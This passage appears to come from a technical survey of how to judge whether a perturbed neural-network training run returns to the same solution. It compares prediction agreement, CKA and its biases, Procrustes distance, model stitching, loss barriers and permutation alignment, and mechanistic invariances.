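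Defenders of this criterion can reply that the comparison is easy to extend to a wider set of inputs. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues compared networks on blends of photographs. For each of 500 random triples of training images, they took 2,500 points on the plane through the three images and counted how often two networks gave the same label. Two runs of an 18-layer classifier agreed on 83.74% of the points on average. Wider networks generally agreed more.

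Somepalli and colleagues took the results as a sign of strong similarity between runs, and the runs are similar compared with networks of different designs. But the classifiers had a test accuracy of 95.30%, so two runs could disagree on at most about 9.4% of the test images, yet they disagreed on 16.3% of the blends. The bounds from test accuracy therefore do not carry over to new kinds of input, even ones made from the training images.

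Testing on inputs from a different source can also expose differences between runs. Jordan trained a thousand classifiers on ImageNet and estimated that their true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. For language models, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a similar effect on requests unlike the fine-tuning data. In the most extreme case, models fine-tuned with the same examples and settings but different seeds had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. Some researchers take such differences on unfamiliar inputs as a sign that the networks work by different mechanisms.

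Adding more inputs does not always improve the test, however. Somepalli and colleagues prove that a network whose output varies smoothly gives nearly the same output for almost every image of random pixels, so adding a million such images could reveal little more than adding one. The set has to cover inputs that users might plausibly send and on which the networks might plausibly differ. Someone who knows that training never changed the weights of the corner pixel would think to test images with that pixel brightened, but the networks' answers to ordinary images would not suggest this test.

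## Recovery as having similar internal representations

By this criterion, a perturbed run has returned to the same solution once its hidden layers arrange the inputs in the same way as the reference run's. The argument for it is that a network's output leaves out much of the information in its hidden layers. The last hidden layer of an image classifier may produce 512 activations (the numbers its neurons pass on) for each photograph, while the output has only ten scores. Two networks could label every photograph correctly even if trucks have similar activations to cars in one network and to ships in the other. This difference would matter to an engineer who removed the output layer and used the activations to sort vehicles by type.

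According to Klabunde and colleagues, two networks that give different outputs must have different activations at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference. Networks with the same outputs can still have different activations, so comparing activations can detect differences that the disagreement rate misses.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compare two networks' activations without matching individual neurons. For a layer in each network, they compute how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, then compare the two tables of similarities. The rows and columns of both tables stand for the same inputs, so the tables can be compared even if the layers have different widths.

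### Linear CKA step by step

Their measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). The linear version, which is by far the most common, takes four steps:

1. Run the same n inputs through both networks and record the activations at the same layer. This gives a matrix X for the reference run and a matrix Y for the perturbed run, with one row per input and one column per neuron.
2. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean, so that every neuron's activations average zero.
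3. Compute the products YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY, where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. An entry of YᵀX is far from zero when a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other vary together across the inputs.
4. Take the Frobenius norm ‖·‖ of each product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and compute

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the similarity tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, each treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale and 0 if they are unrelated.

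Reordering the neurons, rotating all the activations together or multiplying them all by one positive factor leaves CKA unchanged, but rescaling a single neuron changes it. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the first neuron of the earlier two-neuron network, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x), has activations 0, 0 and 1, and the second has 1, 0 and 0. Swapping the neurons gives a CKA of 1. Multiplying the first neuron's activations by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 also preserves the function, but CKA falls to 56.1 / (1.05 × 66.8), or about 0.80.

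The drop can be much larger in a wide layer. With 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, making one neuron's activations ten times as large lowers CKA to about 0.20, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs cases in which CKA tends to zero. There is no obvious reason why a perturbed run that starts next to its reference run would rescale a neuron tenfold, so a drop this large seems unlikely in practice, but it shows a limitation of CKA.

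Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a similarity measure that does not ignore every invertible linear change to the activations. Earlier measures, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA), ignore all such changes on the grounds that the next layer's weights could undo them. But if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples, a linear change can turn almost any set of activations into any other, so these measures give almost every pair the same score. Gradient descent is also sensitive to scale. In a linear model, it learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, but rotating the inputs does not change how it learns.

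Kwok and colleagues measure their perturbed runs with an angular version:

angle = arccos(CKA)

The angle arccos(CKA) is 0 when two networks' representations are identical up to rotation and scale, and π/2, about 1.57, when they are unrelated. A CKA of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 0.14, and 0.90 to 0.45. The angle is a proper distance, so the angle between two networks is never larger than the sum of their angles to a third. 1 − CKA does not have this property. If a second network is at an angle of 0.3 from the first, and a third is another 0.3 further in the same direction, 1 − CKA is 0.045 for each step but 0.175 between the first and third, which is more than the sum of 0.09. A tolerance on the angle is therefore easier to interpret when an experiment compares several perturbed runs with one reference run and with each other.

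### The layer-matching test

The main argument for CKA in 2019 was that it could match corresponding layers across separately trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random initializations. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer in 99.3% of cases, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the variants of CCA. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well, so CKA's advantage depended on the type of network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison with five 18-layer classifiers and again found that CKA matched each layer to its counterpart.

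The layer-matching test supports using CKA to find corresponding layers, which relies on what networks trained from independent seeds have in common. A recovery criterion should detect what the perturbed run shares with its reference run beyond those common features. Kornblith and colleagues also found that wider networks trained from different seeds have more similar activations, with CKA approaching 1. A fixed tolerance such as "CKA above 0.95" could therefore reject independent seeds of a narrow network but count those of a wide one as recovered.

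They also found that, in the last hidden layer, networks trained with two different seeds agreed along only about ten directions, which is also the number of classes in the data set. A high CKA at that layer may therefore show little more than that both networks separate the ten classes, which their equal accuracy would already suggest.

High scores in early layers can be even less informative. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared a normal classifier with one that had memorized random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, although the filters looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification. This may be because all three networks received the same photographs, and early layers preserve much of the similarity between photographs whatever their weights are.

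### Sensitivity to a few inputs or directions

CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so differences in low-variance directions hardly affect it. It compares each direction in one network with each direction in the other and weights their overlap by the product of their variances. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work by Ding and others, who removed low-variance directions from a network's activations. CKA barely changed, but a simple classifier trained on the remaining activations was significantly less accurate.

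A few unusual inputs can dominate the score for the same reason. Davari and colleagues proved what happens when a share ρ of the inputs moves far away in activation space and the rest stay where they were. Linear CKA between the original and the altered activations tends to

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the moved inputs' original mean ÷ average squared length of all activations) × √(effective dimension)

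where the lengths are those of the centred activations and the effective dimension counts roughly how many directions the activations spread over. Suppose that one typical input out of 10,000 moves and the effective dimension is 25. The limit is then about 0.0005, although the other 9,999 inputs have exactly the same activations as before.

On real activations from a classifier of small photographs, moving a single image's activations brought CKA close to zero, but only at a distance that Davari and colleagues call relatively high. Moving a whole class had the same effect at much shorter distances. They moved the class in a direction that kept the classes separable, so a single linear classifier could still label both the original and the moved activations with over 90% accuracy.

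This problem also occurs outside artificial examples. According to Davari and colleagues, Nguyen and others had traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant images, so outliers can raise the score as well as lower it. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports that disturbing 2% of the data points eventually drove CKA close to zero. Two nearest-neighbour measures fell in the same way, but measures based on the order of distances were more robust because their possible error depends only on the share of outliers.

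For a perturbed run, a low CKA can mean that the whole layer has changed or that a handful of images now produce extreme activations. Recomputing the score without the most extreme images helps tell these cases apart. A change limited to a handful of images may still be a real difference between the networks, but a much narrower one.

### Too few inputs for a wide layer

Even unrelated activations get a high CKA when there are few inputs and many neurons. In a wide layer, each input is much more similar to itself than to any other input. The two similarity tables that CKA compares then both have large values on the diagonal, which is enough to make them look alike.

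Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for random matrices. If both have N inputs and P independent features, it simplifies to

expected CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

| Inputs | Features | Expected CKA of unrelated activations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 512 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 65,536 | 0.87 |
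| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 65,536 | 0.98 |

An early convolutional layer with 64 feature maps of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 features if each value is counted separately. Real activations are correlated, so the effect is usually smaller than the table suggests. Murphy and colleagues still found it when they compared image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures hardly lowered CKA.

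Debiased CKA corrects this by leaving the diagonal out of both tables and adjusting the centring. It gave scores of about zero on the shuffled scans. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that randomly shuffling the m inputs of one network gives debiased CKA a mean of exactly zero and a mean square of 2/(m(m − 3)). With 1,000 inputs, chance scores therefore have a typical size of 0.0014.

Using enough inputs also makes the score more stable. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images, while a version of CKA that focuses on very similar inputs needed 30,000.

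### Calibrating scores by shuffling

A more general correction compares the score with what chance would produce. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the inputs of one network many times (200 in their controlled experiments) and recompute the similarity each time. They take a threshold τ that chance scores exceed at most 5% of the time and rescale the observed score s:

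calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

If s is 0.90, the calibrated score is 0.33 when τ is 0.85 and 0.89 when τ is 0.05. The method works for any similarity measure with a known maximum.

Gröger and colleagues also show that width inflates CKA between related networks. In the setting of their proof, two representations with a true CKA of 0.25 would score about 0.85 on 1,000 inputs with 4,000 features, and the score approaches 1 as the width grows. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which also inflates the score because more layers give more chances of a high one. A perturbed run and its reference run have the same layers, so an experimenter can avoid this by comparing each layer only with its counterpart.

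Calibrating the similarity scores changed the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations converge as the networks grow, even between text and image networks. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between the language models' capability ranking and their linear CKA with the vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models were therefore more likely to place the same inputs close together as the vision models did, but there was little evidence that the overall arrangements of their representations were converging.

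A perturbed run is more usefully compared against the debiased CKA between the reference run and several independent seeds, measured at the same layer and on the same inputs. Calibration by shuffling does not set a tolerance for recovery because its baseline is two unrelated networks, and independent seeds of the same recipe would normally exceed that baseline easily.

### Changing the score without changing the accuracy

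CKA can also be changed deliberately. Davari and colleagues took a trained classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to keep its original outputs while matching the CKA values between its layers to a chosen pattern. Accuracy was 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike and 85.4% when they made them look as different as possible. They also made the chart of CKA values show a Christmas tree and a goblin, with a similar drop in accuracy. In the network whose layers all looked alike, training had pushed a group of images from a single class far away from the others, much as their theorem would suggest.

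*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) cut a trained network in two and rejoined the halves with a linear layer that at first passed the activations on unchanged. Further training penalized the CKA similarity between the activations on the two sides of this layer. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy stayed essentially the same.

Both experiments measure the network's behaviour mainly by its accuracy, which can stay constant while many individual answers change. They are therefore stronger evidence that CKA can change without harming performance than that it can change without altering the function. Ordinary perturbed runs also aren't trained to have a particular CKA. Davari and colleagues say they do not want to discredit CKA, and they urge particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, whereas the researcher controls that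 procedure in the copy-and-perturb experiment.

### Other measures of similarity

**Procrustes distance** measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection of one of them:

d(X, Y) = minimum over rotations and reflections Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Researchers often centre the matrices and scale them to length 1 before computing the Procrustes distance, which then ranges from 0 to √2. Like CKA, this distance ignores rotation, but it gives less weight to dominant directions, so the two measures can rank the same runs differently.

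Suppose the reference run's activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 99 others. Runs A and B have the same variances. Run A reproduces the high-variance direction exactly, but its other directions are unrelated to the reference run's. Run B reproduces every direction with a correlation of 0.8.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100² / (100² + 99) = 0.99 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
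| Procrustes distance | √(2 − 2 × 100/199) = 1.00 | √(2 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.63 |

Run A has almost fully returned according to CKA and Run B has not, but Run B is closer by Procrustes distance. The Procrustes ranking is more useful if the weak directions carry information that later layers use. However, Procrustes distance shares CKA's problem with wide layers. Gröger and colleagues found that its correlation with model capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39 after calibration.

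**Model stitching** tests whether one network can use another's activations. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other with a small trainable layer, usually a linear one, and measures the accuracy of the combined network. Stitching is more lenient than CKA, since the joining layer can undo any invertible linear change. A network with one neuron scaled up tenfold would pass, and the network cut in two above did pass, although its CKA was below 0.7. But because the joining layer is trained on the task, success shows only that the activations contain the information the task needs in a form that the later layers can use.

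**Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA)** is for networks whose activity unfolds over time, such as recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each step. It fits a linear rule to the way each network's recent activity determines its next state, and then compares the two rules. Suppose that one neuron's activity follows sin(ωt) and another's follows cos(ωt). Over whole cycles their correlation is zero, so their CKA is zero too. Yet both obey the same rule:

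next value = 2·cos(ω) × current value − previous value

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) can accept a perturbed run that does the same thing as its reference run with a delay, because it would treat the two as the same process. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) may reject such a run. CKA scores for recurrent networks also depend strongly on architecture. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), networks grouped by architecture on all three tasks studied. A perturbed run has the same architecture as its reference run, so some of their similarity may come from the architecture alone.

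## Recovery as landing in the same linearly connected region

By another criterion, the perturbed run has returned if its final network is linearly connected to the reference run's. Two networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the whole straight line between them in weight space. We can test this by measuring the loss at points along the line. At the halfway point, for example, every weight is the average of its final values in the two runs.

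For a convex loss, such as that of a linear model, any two solutions are linearly connected, because the loss on the straight line between them never rises above the level interpolated from the two ends. A deep network's loss can rise above that level, forming a barrier, so a flat loss along the line is evidence that both runs ended in the same low-loss region. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) describes the outcome of training as determined, up to a linearly connected region, once a change in the data order no longer produces a barrier. Some researchers also take a high barrier as a sign that two networks work by different mechanisms.

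Merging two networks by averaging their weights also requires the loss to stay roughly flat along the straight line between them, so that the averaged network performs about as well as the originals. Equal predictions do not ensure this, since even a two-neuron network can have a loss barrier between it and a copy of itself with the neurons swapped.

### Computing the barrier

Let α be the share of the way from the reference run's weights θ to the perturbed run's weights θ′. The barrier is

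B(θ, θ′) = maximum over α from 0 to 1 of [ L((1 − α)θ + αθ′) − ((1 − α)L(θ) + αL(θ′)) ]

The first term is the loss of the network on the line, and the second is the level interpolated from the two ends. Here is an example with invented losses:

| α | Loss on the line | Interpolated level | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
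| 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The barrier is 0.08 when measured against the loss interpolated linearly between the two ends. Frankle and colleagues instead subtract the average loss of the two ends at every point, which gives 0.41 − 0.30 = 0.11 for the same line. *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari et al., 2021) uses the interpolated loss because a loss that changes steadily from one end to the other then has no barrier. With the average as the baseline, a steady climb from 0.20 to 0.40 would count as a barrier of 0.10. The two definitions agree when both ends have the same loss.

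*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) measures only the midpoint, which saves computation. This seems safe for typical pairs of networks, because in Entezari and colleagues' experiments the value at the midpoint was within 0.0001 of the maximum.

Measured against the interpolated baseline, the barrier can be zero even when the perturbed network is far worse. This happens, for example, if the loss rises linearly from 0.2 at the unperturbed network to 2.0 at the perturbed one. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, therefore also require the two networks to have similar losses, a condition that a recovery experiment needs too.

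### Instability analysis

Frankle and colleagues used the barrier to find out when in training a network's final region is determined. They split a run into two copies at some step k, as Kwok and colleagues later did, but they gave each copy its own data order and random alterations. They then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the finished networks. If the barrier was below 2 percentage points, they called the network stable from step k.

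When the copies separated at initialization, only the smallest network was stable. For the others, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. All of them became stable later in training, as the table shows for test error. The last column is for heavily pruned versions of the same networks.

| Network | Data set | Full network stable from | Pruned network stable from |
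|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | initialization | initialization |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

Frankle and colleagues tested whether copies made later have lower barriers between them only because they have less time to drift apart. They trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps whatever the value of k, and the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. The networks also became stable well before they finished learning. When ResNet-20 became stable, its test error was about 25%, compared with 8.3% at the end of training, and its weights were still closer to their initial values than to their final ones.

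On ImageNet, the result depended on which data was used to measure error. Judged by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the steps tested.

The pruned networks come from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Michael Carbin had proposed earlier. It holds that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could reach the full network's accuracy if trained alone. To find one, they trained the network, removed the smallest weights, rewound the remaining weights to their initial values and trained again. This worked on small tasks but failed on harder ones. ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights ended 3.2 percentage points below the full network's accuracy, and VGG-16 with 1.5% of its weights ended 2.8 points below.

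At these levels of pruning, the subnetworks that fell short of full accuracy were the unstable ones. When Frankle and colleagues rewound the weights to a slightly later step, the subnetworks became stable and, from about the same step, reached full accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that the barrier measures more than geometry, because it separated subnetworks that could reach full accuracy from those that could not. But the link does not always hold. With more than 80% of ResNet-20's weights left, even randomly pruned subnetworks could reach full accuracy, and LeNet's randomly pruned subnetworks fell short despite having almost no barrier.

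Frankle and colleagues also counted the test images that the two copies classified differently. For unpruned networks, they saw no relationship between this count and the barrier, so a perturbed run can pass the linear test and still disagree with its reference run as often as one that fails it. In the pruned versions of ResNet-20, however, disagreement fell from about 1,100 of 10,000 images to about 350 as the subnetworks became stable, or from 50% to 21% of the maximum that their error rates allowed.

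### Distance between weights

Straight-line distance between the two sets of weights is a poor substitute for a barrier, though it takes less compute to measure. Frankle and colleagues compared the distance between two finished copies with the distance between the initial and final weights. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, copies made at the step where the network became stable still ended more than half that distance apart, yet every network on the line between them reached full test accuracy.

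The distance between copies of the full networks also shrank gradually as k increased, with no visible change at the step where the barrier disappeared, so no obvious distance threshold would have identified that step. In pruned networks, the distance fell along with the barrier, but it settled at 25% to 45% of the distance covered in training.

Frankle and colleagues found no clear interpretation for the distance between the two sets of weights, as the symmetries of ReLU networks would suggest, or for the angle between them.

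### Curved paths and chains of networks

Allowing the path to bend makes the test too easy. Take a model with two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = (x² + y² − 1)²

The loss is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The solutions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a barrier of 1 between them because the straight line joining them passes through the centre, where the loss is 1. A path around the circle connects them at zero loss.

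Earlier researchers had found curved low-loss paths between independently trained image classifiers. Frankle and colleagues expected such paths between all the networks they studied, including pairs for which the error along the straight line between them rose to the level of random guessing. A recovery test based on curved paths would therefore accept nearly every run that reaches a low loss, including runs from independent seeds. For a family of networks without activation functions, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that a zero-loss path connects any two zero-loss solutions if their neurons can be reordered, so a test that allows reordering could never reject a zero-loss run in that family.

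The circle also shows that linear connectivity is not always transitive. Two solutions 20 degrees apart have a barrier of about 0.0009, and two solutions 40 degrees apart have one of about 0.014. With a tolerance of 0.001, the solution at 0 degrees is connected to the one at 20, which is connected to the one at 40, but the solutions at 0 and 40 are not connected to each other. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that it makes sense to say two networks lie in "the same" linearly connected region only if linear connectivity is transitive. Several perturbed runs could each be linearly connected to the reference run but not to one another, and it would then be wrong to conclude that they had all reached one region.

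### Permutation alignment

Two runs of a deep network from independent seeds usually have a high barrier between them, but some of it may come only from the order of their neurons. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, in sufficiently wide networks, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent belong to a set "whose elements can be permuted" so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They did not consider rescaling because gradient descent tends to balance the sizes of the weights, whereas it is equally likely to produce any order of the neurons.

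"The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks" conjectures that separately trained networks will likely have no barrier on the straight line between them once their neurons are suitably reordered. The paper proves a version of this only for untrained networks with one wide hidden layer. Testing every reordering of a trained network was impossible, so the paper uses an indirect test on more than 3,000 trained networks. It compares the barriers between separately trained networks with those between randomly reordered copies of a single network, and finds them similar. The conjecture predicts this, but the evidence is weak, because networks that differ in more than the order of their neurons could have barriers of the same size. Barriers in deep networks may also match because both have reached the level of random guessing. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10,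 the barrier between independent seeds was 0.90, the error rate of a random guess among ten classes.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tested the conjecture more directly with three algorithms that search for a good reordering.

**Activation matching** pairs neurons that respond to the same inputs. It scores each possible pair, one neuron from each network, by multiplying their activations on every training example and adding up the products. It then chooses the pairing with the highest total score. For example, suppose neuron 1 of the reference run scores 5 with neuron 1 of the perturbed run and 4 with neuron 2, while neuron 2 of the reference run scores 4 and 0. Keeping the order gives 5 + 0 = 5 and swapping gives 4 + 4 = 8, so the algorithm swaps them, even though this breaks up the highest-scoring pair. Standard methods find the best pairing quickly, one layer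 at a time.

**Weight matching** looks for the reordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together, and it needs no data. It is much harder, because the best order for one layer depends on the order of the neighbouring layers. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their algorithm improves the order of one layer while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until nothing changes. It takes seconds to minutes but may miss the best solution.

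The third algorithm learns a reordering by lowering the loss at the midpoint of the line. It gave the lowest barriers but required by far the most compute.

All three algorithms removed the barrier between fully connected networks trained on MNIST. Weight matching also removed it between very wide versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, but not at standard width. On ImageNet the barrier fell by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, though ordinary training does not produce them. Linear connectivity after alignment therefore depends on how the networks were trained, not only on their architecture.

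A perturbed run starts with its neurons in the same order as the reference run's, so it needs alignment only if its neurons have since exchanged roles. If a loss barrier separates the two runs and alignment removes it, the perturbed run has reached a reordered version of the same region.

### One reordering for a whole training run

Sharma and colleagues tested whether an alignment found at the end of training also holds earlier. They trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different initializations, found a reordering that aligned the finished networks, and applied it to the weights saved at each earlier stage. The error barrier was 3% to 8% throughout training, compared with about 70% between the finished networks without alignment. They call such pairs "essentially" linearly connected, a looser standard than the 2% that Frankle and colleagues allow.

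The same reordering also worked for other copies of the two runs, as long as they branched off after the runs had become stable. Sharma and colleagues also took the pattern of removed weights from one pruned network, reordered it and applied it to the other. After retraining, the second network reached full accuracy with as few as 6.8% of its weights. These results suggest that neurons in matching positions keep similar roles throughout training, which a single low barrier at the end would not show.

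When Sharma and colleagues aligned networks A and B separately to a third network C, the barrier between A and B was much higher than when they aligned A and B directly to each other, although it fell as the networks became wider. They therefore argue that earlier experiments supported only a weak form of the conjecture, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering.

Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, proposes an algorithm that aligns a collection of networks all at once, without choosing one as the anchor. The reference run is a natural anchor in a recovery experiment, but joint alignment could help compare several perturbed runs with one another.

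### Barriers that survive alignment

A barrier left after alignment is only an upper bound on the lowest barrier that some reordering could achieve. If P is the reordering an algorithm found, then

lowest barrier over all reorderings ≤ B(θ, P(θ′))

The algorithm might have missed a better reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ reorderings for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, so nobody can check them all. Weight matching and activation matching also minimize differences between weights or activations rather than the barrier.

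In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, a search sometimes failed even though a good reordering existed. Weight matching could not align the networks saved before about epoch 80, yet the reordering it found at the end of training worked for almost all of them. They therefore do not treat a failed search as evidence against linear connectivity.

The search in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) eliminated the barrier in wide fully connected networks but not in narrower ones, and the paper suggests that narrow networks reach "genuinely different" solutions. That may be true, but the failed search cannot establish it. For the same reason, the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues is almost impossible to refute in realistic networks.

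Averaging can also cause part of the barrier. According to *REPAIR* (2022), the neurons of an averaged network respond less strongly to changes in the input, and in deeper layers their activations become nearly constant. This can begin when matched neurons are imperfectly correlated. If two matched neurons have equal variance and a correlation of r, the average of their activations has (1 + r)/2 times that variance, or 75% when r is 0.5. The paper corrects for this by renormalizing the activations of the averaged network. This can make the average more useful, but the corrected network no longer lies on the straight line between the original two, so its loss doesn't measure the barrier along that line.

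### Low barriers in wide networks

In wide networks, even a very low barrier may not show that a perturbed run returned to the same solution. Entezari and colleagues found a barrier of only 0.017, without any alignment, between networks trained independently on MNIST with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. A test with a 2% tolerance would count these networks as the same solution.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) compared independently trained ResNet-20 networks at up to 32 times the standard width. The barrier after alignment fell with width, but the correlation between matched neurons did not improve correspondingly. The paper's explanation is that wide networks tolerate noise better, so averaging damages them less.

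Wider networks do not always have lower barriers. Entezari and colleagues found that barriers between unaligned networks first rose with width and then fell, peaking at about the size needed to fit the training data. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, show in a theoretical model of two-layer ReLU networks that the barrier after alignment follows a double-descent curve as width grows. Entezari and colleagues also found that adding layers raised the barrier sharply until it levelled off.

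Independently seeded runs used as a baseline for the barrier need the same width and depth as the perturbed run. The barrier is also worth computing before alignment, because alignment may bring the independent runs below the tolerance too.

### Transformers and wider symmetries

Reordering neurons is often not enough to connect independently trained transformers. Attention scores depend only on the products of queries and keys. Suppose a head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, has a single query weight of 2 and a single key weight of 3, which multiply to 6. A second head with weights −2 and −3 has the same product and computes the same function, but averaging the two heads gives weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged head gives every word the same score, relevant or not. Reordering does not help because each head has only one query weight and one key weight.

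Theus and colleagues allow four kinds of change to the weights:

- permutations, which reorder neurons
- semi-permutations, which can also split a neuron or an attention head into weighted shares
- orthogonal transformations, which rotate or reflect a whole list of activations
- invertible transformations, which include any linear change that another layer can undo

Each kind includes the one before it, but preserves the function only in certain parts of a network. Rotations can preserve it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Between layers, a transformer typically rescales this list by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change, so rotating the list along with all the weights that read from it or write to it leaves the output the same. Invertible transformations can preserve the function inside an attention head, where a change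 to the queries can cancel a change to the keys, as the two minus signs did above.

Theus and colleagues align two transformers by looking for one rotation of the residual stream and, in every layer, a reordering of the feed-forward neurons and a matching of the attention heads. They compare heads by the products of their weights, which the invertible transformations do not change. Their most flexible method starts from a weight-matching solution and then trains the alignment to lower the loss. They report the first low-barrier and zero-barrier linear paths between independently trained vision transformers and between independently trained GPT-2 models.

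Soft permutations can match one neuron to several others, and they preserve the network's function only approximately. In experiments, they improved the averaged networks, but they are less suitable for testing recovery because one end of the line is no longer exactly the network that training produced.

Permutations alone may be enough to connect networks with some transformer-related architectures. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports this result for networks that send each input to a few of many specialized subnetworks.

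*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends alignment to much larger models and learns only the orthogonal and invertible transformations, not the reordering of neurons or heads. The formula used to represent these transformations limits which ones the search can find. The Cayley transform is fast and numerically stable but cannot represent a rotation or reflection that exactly reverses some direction. The change from weights of 2 and 3 to −2 and −3 is such a reversal. The matrix exponential can represent all rotations but no reflections, and it takes more computation. A barrier that remains after a search with one formula may therefore disappear after a search with another.

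## Recovery as using the same mechanisms

An image classifier can recognize a cow by the animal's shape or by the grass behind it. Cows usually stand on grass, so two networks that rely on different features may both label the same photographs correctly but label a cow on a beach differently. Some researchers therefore compare networks by their mechanisms, because a network's behaviour on new inputs depends on how it computes its answers. By this criterion, a perturbed run has returned to the same solution only if it computes its answers in the same way as the reference run.

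Such a test would answer the main objection to comparing predictions, that agreement on the chosen inputs is weak evidence of agreement on others. An engineer who knows that both networks rely on shape can expect them to agree about the cow on the beach without testing them on a photograph of one. The hard part is deciding what counts as the same way of computing. Researchers have described mechanisms by the input features a network depends on and by the algorithm it carries out.

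### Shared invariances

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, describe a mechanism by the changes to an input that do not affect the network's loss. They assume that a few independent variables, such as shape and background, generate each image. An intervention resets one variable and leaves the others alone, for instance by giving every photograph a random background. A network is invariant to the intervention if

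average loss on the altered inputs = loss on the original inputs

Two networks with weights θ and θ′ are mechanistically similar if I(θ) = I(θ′), where I(θ) is the set of interventions to which the network with weights θ is invariant. The network that relies on shape is invariant to a change of background and the one that relies on grass is not, so they are not mechanistically similar even if they make the same predictions on every ordinary photograph.

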